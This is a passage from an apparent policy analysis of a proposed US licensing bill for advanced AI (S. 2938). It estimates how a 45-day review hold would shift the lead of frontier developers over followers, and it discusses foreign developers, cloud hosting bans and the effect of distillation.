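If the leader had to finish each review before starting the next training run, it would lose another 45 days each generation. After three generations the follower would be 15 days ahead. If the leader could keep training during the review, the lag between releases would stay at 75 days. The leader's technical lead would still be 120 days, because it would already have the model and might be using it internally.

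The estimate of four months is uncertain. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was three months, and according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the lag has ranged from roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A 45-day hold would remove half of a three-month lead but only about a fifth of a seven-month one. Such comparisons also test coding in simple, standard setups, according to Interconnects, rather than in tools like Claude Code that developers train their models to use. The lag also varies by task. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly.

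Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones. The gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are often much smaller, so delaying only one of them could easily change which company leads. All three would be above either threshold, but their reviews might take different amounts of time.

### Foreign developers

S. 2938 applies to anyone who deploys an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company that sells access to American customers. The United States could bar such a company from its market until it complied.

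That pressure works best on companies that need American customers. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 without FAA certification, so U.S. airlines couldn't fly it, but Chinese airlines had already ordered hundreds. Chinese AI developers also have a large market at home. A European developer would probably find it harder to do without American customers.

The GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, offers some evidence on how to design the penalty. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share or none. They suggest that these sites were risking a fine based on their worldwide revenue for the sake of a few European customers. A similar American penalty might persuade a foreign developer to apply for a licence even if it did little business in the United States, but it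 might also persuade the developer to leave the American market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable.

A company that gives its weights away has less to lose, since it may earn almost nothing from American users. Congress could instead forbid American cloud companies to host large unlicensed models. S. 2938 doesn't clearly do this, because it bans deployment by a system's developer or owner, and a cloud company that only runs a copy may be neither. A hosting ban would reduce legitimate use of foreign models but would not stop a criminal from downloading one. It would also hurt American startups that build their products on Chinese open models, while OpenAI and Google could keep using their own.

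### Followers that learn from the leader

Many followers learn from the leader, whereas the example of the 45-day hold assumes that they advance independently. They read the leader's papers, and some train their models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples and trained a small version of Meta's LLaMA on them, for less than $600 in total. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but published little of it.

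A follower that needs the leader's model has to wait for its release too. Let c be the share of the leader's delay that passes to the follower in this way. A 45-day hold on the leader alone then gives:

new lag = 120 − 45 × (1 − c)

The lag stays at 120 days if c is one, meaning the follower depends on the leader completely, and falls to about 98 days if c is a half and 75 if c is zero. Nobody has a good estimate of c. It is probably high for a company that mainly trains on other models' answers and much lower for one that does its own research.

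Licence conditions could also change how much followers learn from the leader. Requiring better security would make the leader's weights and training methods harder to steal. Requiring the leader to publish its safety cases might help followers, because a detailed explanation of why a model is safe could reveal how it was trained. An agency could publish its tests and the reasons for its decisions but keep the leader's training details confidential. Later applicants would then get the kind of guidance that shortened reviews for medical devices.
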